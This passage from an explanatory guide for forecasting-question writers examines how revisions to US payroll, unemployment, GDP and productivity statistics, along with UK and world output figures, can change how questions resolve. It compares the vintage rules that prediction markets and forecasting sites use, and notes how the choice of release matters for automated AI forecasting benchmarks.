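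Revisions to information jobs go in both directions, so a question writer can't assume that the survey always undercounts them. The revision was upward in seven of the eleven years to 2024, but the revisions for 2023 and 2024 were both downward, as was the preliminary one for 2025. It is safer to set the threshold further from the expected value, or to ask about a change over several years. Monthly changes are also uncertain. The standard error of a one-month change in information employment is about 9,200, which makes the 90% interval roughly plus or minus 15,000. In its October 2026 report, BLS published losses of 21,000 for August, 11,000 for September and 1,000 for October, and only the August loss is outside that interval.

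Job counts by industry can also change without anyone being hired or fired, because state agencies and BLS update the industry codes that tax records give each workplace. In the March 2024 benchmark, a recoding moved about 50,000 jobs from computer and peripheral equipment manufacturing to corporate managing offices. This shifted them from manufacturing to professional and business services. BLS rebuilt both series consistently back to 2005, but a question that fixed its starting level in 2023 and looked up the ending level in 2025 would have recorded a fall in computer manufacturing jobs that never took place. A resolver should take both levels from the same release.

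Smaller areas also have larger revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts the average preliminary revision for states at 0.4% for March 2026, four times the national figure.

### The survey behind the unemployment rate

The payroll survey breaks down jobs by industry but not by age or occupation, so questions about young workers or particular occupations usually depend on the household survey, which also produces the unemployment rate. The Census Bureau conducts the household survey for BLS, with a sample of about 60,000 households. Someone who loses a salaried job and starts freelancing drops out of the payroll figures, but the household survey still counts that person as employed.

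BLS hardly revises the unemployment rate. Each month it revises the previous two months of payroll figures, but it changes past unemployment rates only once a year, when it recalculates five years of seasonal factors. The next revision is due on January 8, 2027, with the figures for December 2026. It could therefore change the answer to a question about the highest unemployment rate of 2026 on the day the year's last figure comes out.

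The lack of revisions makes the unemployment rate easy to use in a question, but doesn't make it accurate. There are no tax records of unemployed people who are looking for work, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics has no fuller count to correct the survey against. The October 2026 issue of *The Employment Situation* gives a 90% interval of plus or minus 0.3 points for the monthly change in the rate when the rate is around 6%. A change in household employment has to reach about 650,000 people to be statistically significant, compared with 122,000 for payrolls.

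Fewer households answer the survey than a decade ago. In January 2026, when storms disrupted interviewing, the response rate was 64.3%, which would be about 39,000 of 60,000 households. The published intervals allow for the chance of an unusual sample, but not for the possibility that people who refuse differ from people who answer.

Employment levels are also affected by population controls, the Census Bureau estimates that BLS uses to scale the survey up to the whole population. BLS usually brings in new controls each January without changing earlier months, which leaves a break in the series. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Other Big Jobs Revision That Matters This Year*, the population aged 16 and over normally grows by 120,000 to 220,000 a month, but in three recent Januaries it changed by +1.12 million, −450,000 and +3.05 million. Household employment fell by 123,000 between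 November 2025 and November 2026, from 163,760,000 to 163,637,000, but that period includes one of these breaks, so the fall isn't a count of lost jobs. Rates are much less sensitive because new controls change both the number of unemployed people and the labor force.

The timing also changed in 2026. BLS published the January estimates with the old controls and scheduled a revision for March 6, so the household figures for that month have two vintages, which is unusual. A question written on the assumption that household figures are never revised a month later would have had a false premise.

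### Young workers and AI-exposed occupations

Many people expect AI to affect junior office workers first, and the household survey is weakest for small groups like this one. As a rough guide, if a group makes up a share s of the labor force and has an unemployment rate near 6%, the interval for the monthly change in its rate is

± 0.3 / √s points.

This estimate ignores the details of the survey's design. For a group that makes up 1% of the labor force, it gives a margin of 0.3 / 0.1, or plus or minus 3 points. Software developers under 25 are a smaller group, so a rise in their unemployment rate from 5% to 8% in one month could easily be chance.

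Teenagers, who make up about 4% of the labor force, had an unemployment rate of 14.6% in June 2026, 12.1% in July and 14.1% in August, while the national rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.2%. The rate for Hispanic teenagers went from 20.1% to 9.8% to 18.6% over the same months. Among people aged 25 and over without a high school diploma, the rate rose from 4.3% in September to 5.8% in October, then fell to 5.0% in November. Nothing in the economy that summer and fall would explain swings this large. A question asking whether the rate for such a group will rise by 2 points "in any month" is almost certain to resolve Yes if it stays open long enough.

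Averaging over a quarter or a year reduces the noise, and using a wider group reduces it further. The writer also has to check that the table covers the same group as the question. The BLS unemployment rate for people with a bachelor's degree, 2.4% in November 2026, covers only those aged 25 and over, so it excludes a 22-year-old who graduated in May and can't find a job. The teenage series also excludes that graduate because it stops at 19.

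Unemployment rates by occupation have a similar gap. BLS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so these rates leave out people who have never worked. These new entrants numbered 778,000 in October 2026, or 11% of all unemployed people. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates but keeping their current staff, the unemployment rate for programmers could stay flat while many would-be programmers look for work. A question about employment in the occupation, averaged over a year and limited to an age group, would come closer to what people want to know. It would still need to name a source for the calculation, because the monthly jobs report has no table of detailed occupation by age.

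## How far GDP and productivity figures are revised

BLS can check its job counts against tax records, but no full count of GDP exists. In the BEA study *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024) point out that the true value of GDP is unobservable, so BEA can't measure how accurate its estimates are and instead measures how much they change.

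### From the advance estimate to the comprehensive update

BEA publishes an advance estimate of each quarter's growth about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second estimate after 60 days and a third after 90. It doesn't normally revise the quarter again until late September, when an annual update revises several past years. About every five years, a comprehensive update goes back further and can change definitions, so one quarter can easily have seven published growth rates.

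BEA has published five estimates of the change in real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for inflation, for the first quarter of 2025 so far. The advance estimate was a fall at an annual rate of 0.3%. The second estimate, a month later, was a slightly smaller fall (RTTNews, *U.S. Economy Shrinks Slightly Less Than Previously Estimated In Q1*), and the third, a month after that, was a larger one (RTTNews, *U.S. Economy Shrinks More Than Previously Estimated In Q1*). BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025), which included that year's annual update, made the fall larger again. After the September 2026 update, the chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows a small rise.

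| Estimate | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | −0.3% | 2.0% |
| Second | −0.2% | 1.6% |
| Third | −0.5% | 2.1% |
| September 2025 update | −0.6% | |
| September 2026 update | +0.1% | 2.5% |

The question "Did US GDP fall in the first quarter of 2025?" would have resolved Yes on every figure BEA published for 17 months, but it has resolved No since September 30, 2026.

In April, FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) showed growth of 2.0% for the first quarter of 2026. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) lowered this to 1.6%, and by late June FRED was showing 2.1%. A question with a threshold of "2.0% or more" would have gone from Yes to No and back to Yes within two months.

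### The size of a typical revision

Fixler and colleagues compared the successive GDP estimates for 1999 to 2022. The table gives their mean absolute revisions to nominal (current-dollar) GDP growth, in annualized percentage points. A mean absolute revision is the average size of the changes, ignoring their sign.

| Later estimate | Average change from the estimate before it | Average change from the advance estimate |
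|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| First annual | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Second annual | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| Third annual | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Latest | 0.64 | 1.29 |

The first annual update changes growth about twice as much as the third estimate does. Waiting for the third estimate before settling a question therefore avoids only the smaller revisions.

Revisions to real GDP are slightly smaller. From the advance estimate to the latest one, they average 1.21 points ignoring the sign and 0.00 with the sign included. An older table from BEA (2023), covering 1996 to 2022, shows average revisions ignoring the sign of 0.5 points from the advance to the second estimate and 0.6 from the advance to the third. With the sign included, the averages are 0.1 or less at every step. So BEA's first estimate of overall growth has been about as likely to be too high as too low.

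For a single quarter's GDP growth, the revision from the advance estimate to the latest has a standard deviation of 1.56 points. Fixler and colleagues tested whether revisions were normally distributed for a later vintage and could not reject it. If they are normal here too, nine in ten will fall within 1.645 × 1.56 ≈ 2.6 points either way. A quarter with an advance estimate of 2% could plausibly end up anywhere between a 0.6% contraction and 4.6% growth.

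Fixler and colleagues also report that the advance estimate had the same sign as the latest one 97% of the time. This figure is for nominal GDP, which grew by 4.6% a year on average and rarely comes close to zero, so it is less reassuring for questions about recessions than it sounds. Real growth is lower by the rate of inflation, so it changes sign more easily, as it did for the first quarter of 2025.

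Early revisions have become smaller, but they can still be large in some quarters. BEA (2026) puts the average change in real growth from the advance to the third estimate at 0.52 percentage points for 2000 to 2024, and says it has more than halved since 2010–2014. One reason is that in 2015 and 2016 the Census Bureau began sending BEA trade and inventory data earlier. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the growth estimate by 0.9 points in one month, close to the top of the 90% range that Fixler and colleagues calculated for revisions from the advance to the second estimate (−0.87 to +1.07).

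About two thirds of that increase came from higher spending, as BEA raised its estimate of nominal growth from 5.6% to 6.2%. The remaining 0.3 points came from a lower estimate of inflation. A revision to a price index can therefore change the answer to a question about real growth even if the dollar figures stay the same.

Questions about parts of GDP need much wider margins. The AI boom shows up mainly in business investment, where data centers count as structures, servers as equipment and software as intellectual property. From the advance to the latest estimate, the average revision to real growth was 8.3 points for structures and 4.7 points for equipment and intellectual property together, compared with 1.0 for consumer services. BEA's first estimate of a state's quarterly growth also differs by an average of 1.92 points from the estimate in the next annual update, so the answer to a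 question about growth in a single state with many data centers could easily change.

### The September 2026 update

BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* lists the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026 as open to revision. BEA added newly available sources, including tax statistics and a new annual Census survey of businesses. BEA (2026) also announced that a composite price index, which includes prices for game publishing and web hosting, would replace the consumer price index for software and accessories. BEA divides spending by a price index to get real quantities, so if the new index rises by one point less than the old one, real spending on the software it covers grows by about one point more.

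The update also changed a measure that economists use to judge whether the US is in a recession: real personal income excluding government transfers such as Social Security. According to *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, this measure was still below its January 2025 level in the previous release. After the update it was 1.6% above that level, largely because of a revised price index. The answer to a question asking whether real income had recovered would have changed from no to yes.

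Each year, the third estimate of second-quarter GDP comes out on the same day as the annual update. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised its estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5% to 2.2%, a 0.7-point revision that is about twice the usual change between the second and third estimates. A question about the third estimate is therefore riskier for the second quarter than for the other three, just as a question about the third print of payrolls is riskier for November.

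### Productivity inherits both kinds of revision

The exact link between productivity growth p, output growth y and hours growth h is:

1 + p = (1 + y) / (1 + h)

If output rises by 2.5% in a year and hours rise by 0.9%, productivity rises by 1.025 / 1.009 − 1 ≈ 1.6%. Suppose BLS then finds that it had overcounted jobs at the end of the year by 0.5%, about the size of the March 2025 benchmark revision. If hours per job stay the same, hours rose by only 0.4%, and productivity growth becomes 1.025 / 1.004 − 1 ≈ 2.1%. The revision changes the answer to "Will productivity grow by at least 2%?" from No to Yes.

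When BLS revises its job counts down, BEA doesn't automatically lower its output figures, because it measures GDP by adding up spending. It uses job counts from tax records in a separate total, gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up what people and firms earn. In principle the two totals are equal, but they differ because they come from different data. BLS takes the output in its productivity figures from the spending side.

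The published data followed this pattern after the 2025 benchmark revision. BLS lowered hours growth for the third quarter of 2025, which raised its estimate of productivity growth for that quarter by 0.3 points. That quarter came after the benchmark month, March 2025, so the change reflects the carried-forward job counts and new seasonal factors. The benchmark itself lowers hours growth during the year to March 2025, by about half a point at an annual rate in most quarters.

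In the third quarter of 2026, the productivity revision came from output. Economists polled by Reuters expected BLS to raise productivity growth by 0.9 points, the same as the GDP revision, but BLS raised it by 1.3 points. One likely reason is that the nonfarm business sector produces only about three quarters of GDP. If the whole GDP revision falls within that sector, its output growth rises by 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 points. A forecaster estimating how a GDP revision will affect productivity should therefore check which sectors it came from.

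Revisions affect questions about full-year growth less. Before the December revision, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported 2.1% growth from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. Adding 1.3 percentage points to one quarter's annualized rate raises the level of productivity by about 0.3%, so the yearly figure would rise to about 2.4% if the earlier quarters didn't change.

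Reuters suggested that the jump in productivity could explain why hiring was slow while GDP grew quickly. This is partly true by definition, because slow growth in hours raises measured productivity. A large upward revision to GDP will make AI look more like a substitute for workers, whether or not any firm has used it to replace anyone.

### Whether anyone can predict a revision

If BEA's revisions were predictable, forecasters could do better than copying the first estimate when a question settles on a later vintage. Economists call predictable revisions noise and unpredictable ones news.

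Revisions are news if the first print F is the best forecast possible with the information available. The final figure T then equals F plus a surprise uncorrelated with F. Revisions are noise if F equals T plus a measurement error e. The revision, T − F, is then −e, which tends to be negative when F is unusually high. Researchers can test which description fits better by checking whether high first prints usually come down and low ones go up.

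The difference matters most for extreme figures. If revisions are news, the best guess for the final figure is simply the first print. If they are noise, the best guess is

average growth + k × (F − average growth), where k = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e)).

For example, suppose average growth is 2%, the standard deviation of true growth is 2.5 points and that of the error is 1.56. Then k is about 0.72, and after a first print of 6% the best guess of true growth is 4.9%. A forecaster who assumed that revisions are news would guess 6%. If the question's threshold were 5%, the two guesses would fall on opposite sides of it.

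Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro studied revisions to estimates of gross national product, a close relative of GDP, in *News or Noise?* (1986). The revisions were large. If the first figure showed no growth, one could be 80% confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8%. But they couldn't forecast the revisions, which means that the statistical agency was using its information well. The standard deviation in Fixler and colleagues' study gives a narrower 80% range of about ±2.0 points, but the two studies cover different periods and define the final figure differently.

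Later work needed a record of what the data looked like on past dates. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built one at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and described it in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001). It contains a snapshot, for each quarter since late 1965, of the figures an economist would have had at the time. They used these snapshots to rerun well-known studies and found that some of the results depended on which vintage of the data was used. A question writer can use the data set to see how a draft question would have resolved in past decades.

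S. Borağan Aruoba's *Data Revisions Are Not Well Behaved* (2008) uses real-time data to study revisions to several major US statistics. The revisions did not average zero, were large compared with the original figures, and could be partly predicted from information available at the first announcement. This contradicts Mankiw and Shapiro's finding, although the two papers covered different variables and periods.

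Fixler and colleagues' data support both views, depending on the series. The average revision is zero for real GDP, but the advance estimate of growth was on average 1.00 points too low for real business investment and 3.04 points too low for structures. They conclude that none of these averages differs statistically from zero, but a simple check casts some doubt on this. Revisions to business investment have a standard deviation of 4.14 points, so over 96 quarters the standard error of the average is 4.14 / √96 ≈ 0.42. The average is therefore more than two standard errors above zero, and for structures it is almost three. Some of this could be chance, because the study covers many series, and revisions in neighboring quarters may not be independent. Still, a forecaster asked about a later vintage of business investment has some reason to expect a figure above the first print.

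GDI may also help forecast revisions to GDP. Jeremy Nalewaik, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, argued in 2010 that BEA's GDP estimates tend to move toward the early GDI figure. This happened for the second quarter of 2026. In August, BEA estimated GDP growth at 1.5% and GDI growth at 2.2%, and in September it revised GDP growth to 2.2%. But it also raised GDI growth to 2.6% in September and cut it to 2.3% in November, so GDI was no more settled than GDP. For the third quarter, the two estimates are only 0.1 percentage points apart, too close to help a forecaster much.

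### Britain's pandemic recovery and the size of the world economy

Some of the largest recent revisions happened outside the US. In September 2023, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) announced that it had revised the fall in GDP in 2020 from 11.0% to 10.4%, and growth in 2021 from 7.6% to 8.7%, after replacing early data with fuller surveys of firms' costs and stocks.

Both changes raised the level of GDP, so their effects added together. The old figures showed the British economy 1.2% smaller in the last quarter of 2021 than before the pandemic, while the new ones showed it 0.6% larger. The answer to "Will UK GDP be back above its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2021?" therefore changed from No to Yes almost two years after the reference period. The revision also put the UK's recovery ahead of Germany's, which would have changed the answer to questions comparing the two.

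Estimates of world output can change even if no country revises its own accounts. To add up GDP across countries, economists often convert each currency at purchasing-power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which it would buy the same goods in every country. The World Bank coordinates the price surveys behind these rates, and new rounds appear only every few years. The round published in December 2007 found that prices in China were higher than earlier estimates, which cut the PPP value of China's economy by about 40%. The International Monetary Fund then lowered its estimate of 2007 world growth from 5.2% to 4.7%.

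World growth is an average of national growth rates, weighted by each country's share of output, so revising those shares can change it. Suppose China grows by 11% and everyone else by 4%. With a Chinese share of 16%, world growth is 0.16 × 11 + 0.84 × 4 ≈ 5.1%. With a share of 11%, it is about 4.8%.

The choice of country weights matters for forecasts of AI-driven growth because the growth might start in one country. The US accounts for about 15% of world output at PPP and about 26% at market exchange rates. If the US grew by 15% in a year and the rest of the world by 3%, world growth would be 4.8% with PPP weights and 6.1% with market exchange rate weights. A question with a threshold of 5% or 6% would resolve differently depending on the weights, so the criteria should specify which to use.

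### Revisions and the height of the threshold

Whether a revision changes a question's answer depends on how far the advance estimate is from the threshold. If revisions to quarterly real growth average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points, the chance that the latest figure falls on the other side of the threshold from the advance estimate is as follows.

| Margin at the advance estimate | Chance of a flip |
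|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 37% |
| 1 point | 26% |
| 2 points | 10% |
| 3 points | 3% |
| 5 points | under 0.1% |

Annual growth is revised less than quarterly growth, because errors in different quarters partly cancel out and the rate isn't annualized from three months of data. In BEA slides, the average revision to annual growth for 1983 to 2009 is 0.28 to 0.39 percentage points, depending on the starting annual estimate.

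Revisions of that size still matter for a threshold of 3%. In March 2026, FRED showed US growth of 2.5% in 2022, 2.9% in 2023, 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. All four years were within a point of 3%, and two were within 0.2 points, which is less than a typical revision. The economists in the Chicago Fed paper expected growth below 3%, or above 3% if AI progresses rapidly, so 3% is a natural threshold for a question about AI.

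Discussions of explosive growth from AI often use a threshold of 15% or 30% a year. No year in the FRED table, including 2021 with its 6.2% rebound, comes within eight points of either. If growth did take off, the uncertainty about the outcome would be far larger than any revision. Someone who thinks annual growth is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 40% would give only a 6% chance to a result within one point of 30%.

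Revisions would probably be larger if the economy grew by 30%. The ONS revised its figure for 2021 by 1.1 points, about a seventh of the growth it had first estimated, and a seventh of 30% is about four points. New products would add to the uncertainty, since BEA has to decide how much of the extra spending is higher prices and how much is real growth. A first estimate of 28% or 32% could therefore be revised across a 30% threshold, but an estimate of 10% or 50% almost certainly would not be.

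For thresholds this high, the choice between quarterly and annual growth matters much more than which release of the data is used. BEA's advance estimate for the third quarter of 2020, released that October, put growth at an annual rate of 33.1% as businesses reopened after the first lockdowns. The question "Will US GDP growth exceed 30% before 2030?" would have resolved Yes on that release if it had accepted a single quarter's annualized rate, even though GDP shrank over the full year.

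## Choosing which release counts

Almost no revision would change the answer to a question with a threshold of 30% growth. But most questions set the threshold close to what people expect, where a revision could change the answer, so the writer has to choose a vintage rule, which specifies the release that counts. Question writers use four such rules: the first published value, the value on a fixed date, the value after a named update, and whatever value the source shows when the resolver checks it.

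The payroll figures for June 2025 show how the choice can decide the answer. nteract's *The jobs report has a second draft*, an interactive guide to revisions, adds a later figure to the three already described: a loss of 20,000 in the data of March 2026. If the question was "Did US employers add jobs in June 2025?", the four rules give these answers:

| Vintage rule | Figure that counts | Answer |
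|---|---|---|
| First print | +147,000 (July 3, 2025) | Yes |
| Value on August 31, 2025 | +14,000 | Yes |
| Third print | −13,000 (September 5, 2025) | No |
| Latest figure, looked up on March 6, 2026 | −20,000 | No |

A fixed date of September 30 would have turned the second answer into a No.

### First prints

Exchanges mostly use first prints. Under Kalshi's *GDP* terms for contracts on quarterly growth, revisions "made after Expiration will not be accounted for". That rule alone doesn't select the first print, because a contract can expire as late as three months after the scheduled release, and BEA has normally published its third estimate by then. A separate clause moves the expiration earlier once BEA publishes a figure, and the value BEA shows at 10:00 that morning counts. A contract on growth of "more than 2.0%" in the first quarter of 2026 therefore pays No, because the advance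 estimate was exactly 2.0%. Without the second clause, it would have paid Yes on the third estimate of 2.1%.

Kalshi's *PAYROLLS* directs the resolver to the BLS jobs report for the month, which usually gives the number in its first sentence. Its example is the January 2022 report, which opened with a gain of 467,000 jobs. A dated press release suits a question that resolves on the first published figure, because BLS doesn't rewrite the release when the figures in its database change.

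One Polymarket market, copied on Struct's *US GDP growth in Q2 2026*, settles on the BEA release titled "Advance Estimate" and excludes anything published afterwards. BEA later raised its figure for that quarter from 1.5% to 2.2%, but this didn't change who won.

Like the job openings question, Good Judgment Open's *What will be the difference in the artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption* uses the wording "as first reported". It asked how far OpenAI would lead Anthropic among Ramp's customers in April 2026. The wording protects forecasters if Ramp recalculates its old months, but the resolver has to download the data from a live chart, so someone needs to save the file on the day it appears.

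A first-print rule gets harder to apply when a question covers more than one reference period. Good Judgment Open's *When will the US next report continued unemployment claims reaching or exceeding* (2025) required two weeks in a row at two million or more. Its criteria give the example of a week first reported at 2.00 million, which counts even if the Labor Department later revises it to 1.99 million. By the time the second week's figure comes out, though, the department may already have revised the first week's, so the resolver may have to collect the two first prints from separate releases.

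Wording that sounds more careful can be less clear. Kalshi's *ECONSTAT*, a general template for economic statistics, uses the "first non-preliminary release". BLS calls its first productivity figure for a quarter preliminary and the next one revised, so a literal reader would use the second. Kalshi probably means the first, because one of the template's examples is a revised inflation figure that doesn't count. The two readings would give opposite answers to the 4% productivity question at the start. The same phrase appears in *U.S. nonfarm productivity YoY above 3% in any 2026 quarter*, the Solflare app's listing of a Kalshi market. That listing also names the jobs report and the consumer price index as its sources, and neither contains productivity growth.

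### Fixed dates and named updates

Agencies sometimes make a mistake in a release and correct it within hours. A strict first-print rule would settle the question on the mistake. *What will US employment-population ratio for ages 25-54 be for these months*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money, avoids this by settling 72 hours after the release. The delay "allows for immediate corrections, but not subsequent revisions".

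Polymarket has a similar device, which Polymarket Guide's *Additional Clauses* calls the data finalization clause. Resolution is "delayed for a set period of time to account for data changes", such as new estimates of an earthquake's magnitude. Polymarket's earthquake markets use the latest figure available after 24 hours, which works because the US Geological Survey makes many of its changes quickly. A 24-hour wait would catch a typing error in a GDP release but miss every scheduled revision.

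A calendar date is easy to check, but it selects a different vintage if the agency publishes late. A writer might choose December 31 because BEA has normally released its third estimate of third-quarter growth by then. After a long government shutdown, the same date might select the first estimate, or no figure. Naming the release is safer, with a date added only as a deadline.

Specifying when to read the data also settles which figures go into a total or average. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the average monthly change in US total nonfarm private* (2025) asked about a jobs series from the payroll company ADP. The resolver had to read all three months of the first quarter from FRED once ADP first reported March, which meant using the first published figure for March and the figures for January and February as ADP had revised them by then. The same wording would have removed the ambiguity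 in the question about total job growth in 2025.

Question writers who specify which revisions count need to know the agency's revision schedule. Good Judgment Open's *For which month will the US next report the civilian unemployment rate* (2025) counted the first revision to each month's rate but not the second. Its example of a second revision was a change to May's rate in the release of July data. Payrolls are revised on that schedule but the unemployment rate is not, so most months in the question's period had no revision a month later for the rule to count. Counting a revision also gives a month a second chance to reach the threshold, which makes a Yes slightly more likely than if only the initial figure counted.

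Economists who study the accuracy of forecasts have to choose a vintage too, and they disagree. Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, lists six candidates for the figure to compare with a GDP forecast:

- the initial release
- the first revision, a month later
- the third estimate
- the first annual update
- the last figure before a benchmark revision of the national accounts
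- the latest figure available

Croushore argues that there is no right answer to which release should count, because agencies may revise data forever. An advantage of the last figure before a benchmark revision is that it includes most of the late-arriving data but still uses the methods that forecasters knew. Someone who forecast GDP growth in 1994 was predicting a measure with fixed price weights. In 1996 BEA switched to chain weights, which it updates from year to year, and recalculated the whole history. Scoring the 1994 forecast against the new history would partly measure whether the forecaster foresaw the change in method.

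Waiting for the next comprehensive update could keep a question open for about five years if it asks about growth just after the previous one. The first annual update is a reasonable substitute because it arrives within about 14 months of the quarter's end and usually brings in the largest single round of new data.

### When nobody chooses a release

If a question's criteria name a source but not a release, whoever looks up the figure has to choose the release, and each site has its own default. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the "true answer" unless the author stresses the source. Its example of a question about the true answer asks whether 2021 would be the hottest year on record according to NASA, so naming a publisher doesn't change the default. For payrolls, the closest thing to a true answer is the figure after the benchmark revision, which can come more than a year after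 the first release.

Polymarket also leans toward later data. Its users propose outcomes, other users can dispute them, and holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the disputes. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, voters generally prefer official and final data if the criteria don't specify. That preference can't settle a question about GDP, which has no final figure. A proposal that was valid when a user made it can stand even if contradictory data appear later, but if nobody proposes an outcome before the new data arrive, voters have to take those data into account. Two markets with identical criteria could therefore settle differently, depending on whether someone proposed an outcome before the new data arrived.

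In early April 2026, BLS published its annual benchmark revision of state employment, which cut the number of states shown as gaining jobs in 2025 from 34 to 22, according to the FRED Blog. The question "Did most US states add jobs in 2025?" would have resolved Yes in March and No in mid-April.

A program that requests data from FRED gets the latest revised values unless the programmer specifies otherwise. FRED attaches a "real-time period" to every value, which is the range of dates when that value was current. According to FRED's *Real-Time Periods*, a request that doesn't specify this period returns the values current today. The manual for fredr, a popular R package, *An R Client for the 'FRED' API*, also gives today's date as the default. A program that requests US growth for the first quarter of 2025 without setting the period now receives +0.1%. With the start and end of the period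 both set to April 30, 2025, when BEA published its advance estimate, the program receives −0.3%.

Hard-coding the release date fails if the release is late. It is more reliable for the program to request every vintage and take the earliest value recorded for the reference period. FRED allows this with a start date of July 4, 1776 and an end date of December 31, 9999. The earliest recorded value is the first release only if the archive goes back that far, which the writer should check before the question opens.

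Automatic resolution is already common in tests of AI forecasters. Metaculus runs small tournaments for forecasting bots, with about 60 questions every two weeks. According to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, software creates and resolves the questions using FRED and other public sources, and the company expects this to make the results slightly noisier. Few series get more than one revision in two weeks, so the rule for which release counts probably matters little in these tournaments.

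The choice of release matters more over long horizons. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests AI forecasters on questions from a bank that includes 166 FRED series, with forecasts looking from 7 days to 10 years ahead. It settles the FRED questions again every night against the latest data, so a forecast that scored well one month can score badly the next because an agency revised its figures.

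*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the FRED questions ask whether a series will have risen between two dates. One of its examples is the interest rate on six-month Treasury bills, which was 3.69% in mid-October 2025. The choice of vintage hardly affects that question, because market interest rates are rarely revised. For a survey-based series, a program that stores the starting value and later compares it with a value from a later vintage can get the direction of change wrong. The benchmark revision lowered the March 2025 employment level by 898,000 jobs, so a program that had stored the old number would report a fall in employment until employers had added that many jobs. As with the recoded industries, both values should come from the same vintage.

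### The chance of a flip

How much care the vintage rule deserves depends on how likely a revision is to change the answer. Suppose the first print is above the threshold by a margin d, and the later revision follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The answer flips if the revision is below −d. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

chance of a flip = Φ(−(d + μ) / σ)

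where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The earlier table of flip chances for GDP growth comes from this formula with μ at zero. For a margin of 0.5 points and a σ of 1.5, the chance is Φ(−0.33), or about 37%. If the print is below the threshold, the sign of μ changes and the formula becomes Φ(−(d − μ) / σ).

When the margin is small, the chance of a flip depends heavily on the average revision. In this example, the chance would be 25% if revisions raised growth by 0.5 points on average and 50% if they lowered it by the same amount.

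Agencies often publish the mean absolute revision but not the standard deviation. For a normal distribution centered on zero, the two are linked by

mean absolute revision = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

so dividing by 0.80, or multiplying by about 1.25, gives σ. The BEA data on real growth provide a check. The average revision from the advance to the latest estimate is 1.21 points, which implies a standard deviation of 1.52. The measured one is 1.56. If a series has occasional huge revisions, its true standard deviation will be further above this estimate.

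The normal distribution can understate the chance of a large payroll revision. From the first to the third print, the average revision is 51,000 jobs ignoring sign, so σ is about 64,000, and the average signed revision is +8,000. For a first print of 147,000, the formula puts the chance of a third print below zero at Φ(−155/64), which is under 1%, but this happened to the June 2025 figure. Setting μ to −57,000, the average signed revision for that year, raises the chance to about 8%, though nobody knew that average in July. A writer who wants the chance of a flip below 5% needs a margin of at least 1.64σ, which is about 105,000 jobs for the third print of payrolls, and it would be wise to allow more.

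The writer has to choose the rule before any print exists, so the margin is unknown. Suppose forecasters expect the print to land on the threshold, give or take a standard deviation of s, and that the revision is independent of the print and averages zero. Then

chance of a flip = arctan(σ / s) / π

The formula comes from geometry. Dividing the forecast error by s and the revision by σ gives two independent standard normal variables, so the point they define on a plane is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. The answer flips if the revision is larger than the error and has the opposite sign. The points where this happens form two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(σ / s), out of a full circle of 2π.

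| Spread of the forecast, compared with σ | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 35% |
| Equal | 25% |
| Twice as large | 15% |
| Four times as large | 8% |

A revision is less likely to flip the answer when the series is hard to predict, because the print usually lands well away from the threshold. Moving the threshold away from the expected print also helps, but slowly at first. When σ equals s, the chance of a flip is still 18% with the threshold one standard deviation from the expected print, and about 7% with it two away.

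The assumption that the first print and the revision are independent matches the "news" description of revisions. If revisions are noise, the two are not independent, but the same formula holds with s as the spread of the final figure instead of the first print.

### What a flip costs in points

Suppose a forecaster knows for certain what the final figure will show, but the question settles on a first print that gives the opposite answer with probability ε. The forecaster's Brier score is 0 most of the time and 1 when the answers differ, so it averages ε. Forecasting 1 − ε instead would give an average of

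(1 − ε) × ε² + ε × (1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε)

If ε is 25%, the two averages are 0.25 and 0.19. A forecaster who knew the final figure perfectly but ignored the difference between vintages would do no better than someone who answers 50% to every question.

In the state job figures, the number of states with job growth fell from 34 to 22 after revision, so the answer changed for at least 12 of the 50. Someone who had predicted every state's revised result with certainty would have scored at least 0.24 if the resolver had used the March data.

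Flips also narrow the gap between good and mediocre forecasters. When the answer changes from Yes to No, the score of someone who forecast f worsens by f² − (1 − f)² = 2f − 1. That is 0.8 for a 90% forecast and 0.4 for a 70% forecast. If the intended answer to every question is Yes, a forecaster who always gives 90% averages 0.01 and one who always gives 70% averages 0.09. If one question in ten flips, the averages become 0.09 and 0.13, which halves the better forecaster's lead. A tournament then needs more questions to tell the two apart.

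### Whether to prefer the first print

The reasons to use first prints are mostly practical. Kalshi can pay winners by the day after a contract expires, and forecasters get feedback while they still remember their reasoning. Anyone can check the number in a dated release. Disputes are also less likely. Polymarket Guide criticizes "dispute hunting", in which users challenge an obvious outcome because the source has not yet finalized its data. In a market on whether a very large earthquake would happen before August, a user proposed Yes soon after the Geological Survey reported one, and others had grounds to object because magnitudes are routinely revised. A clause saying that the first report counts would have removed those grounds.

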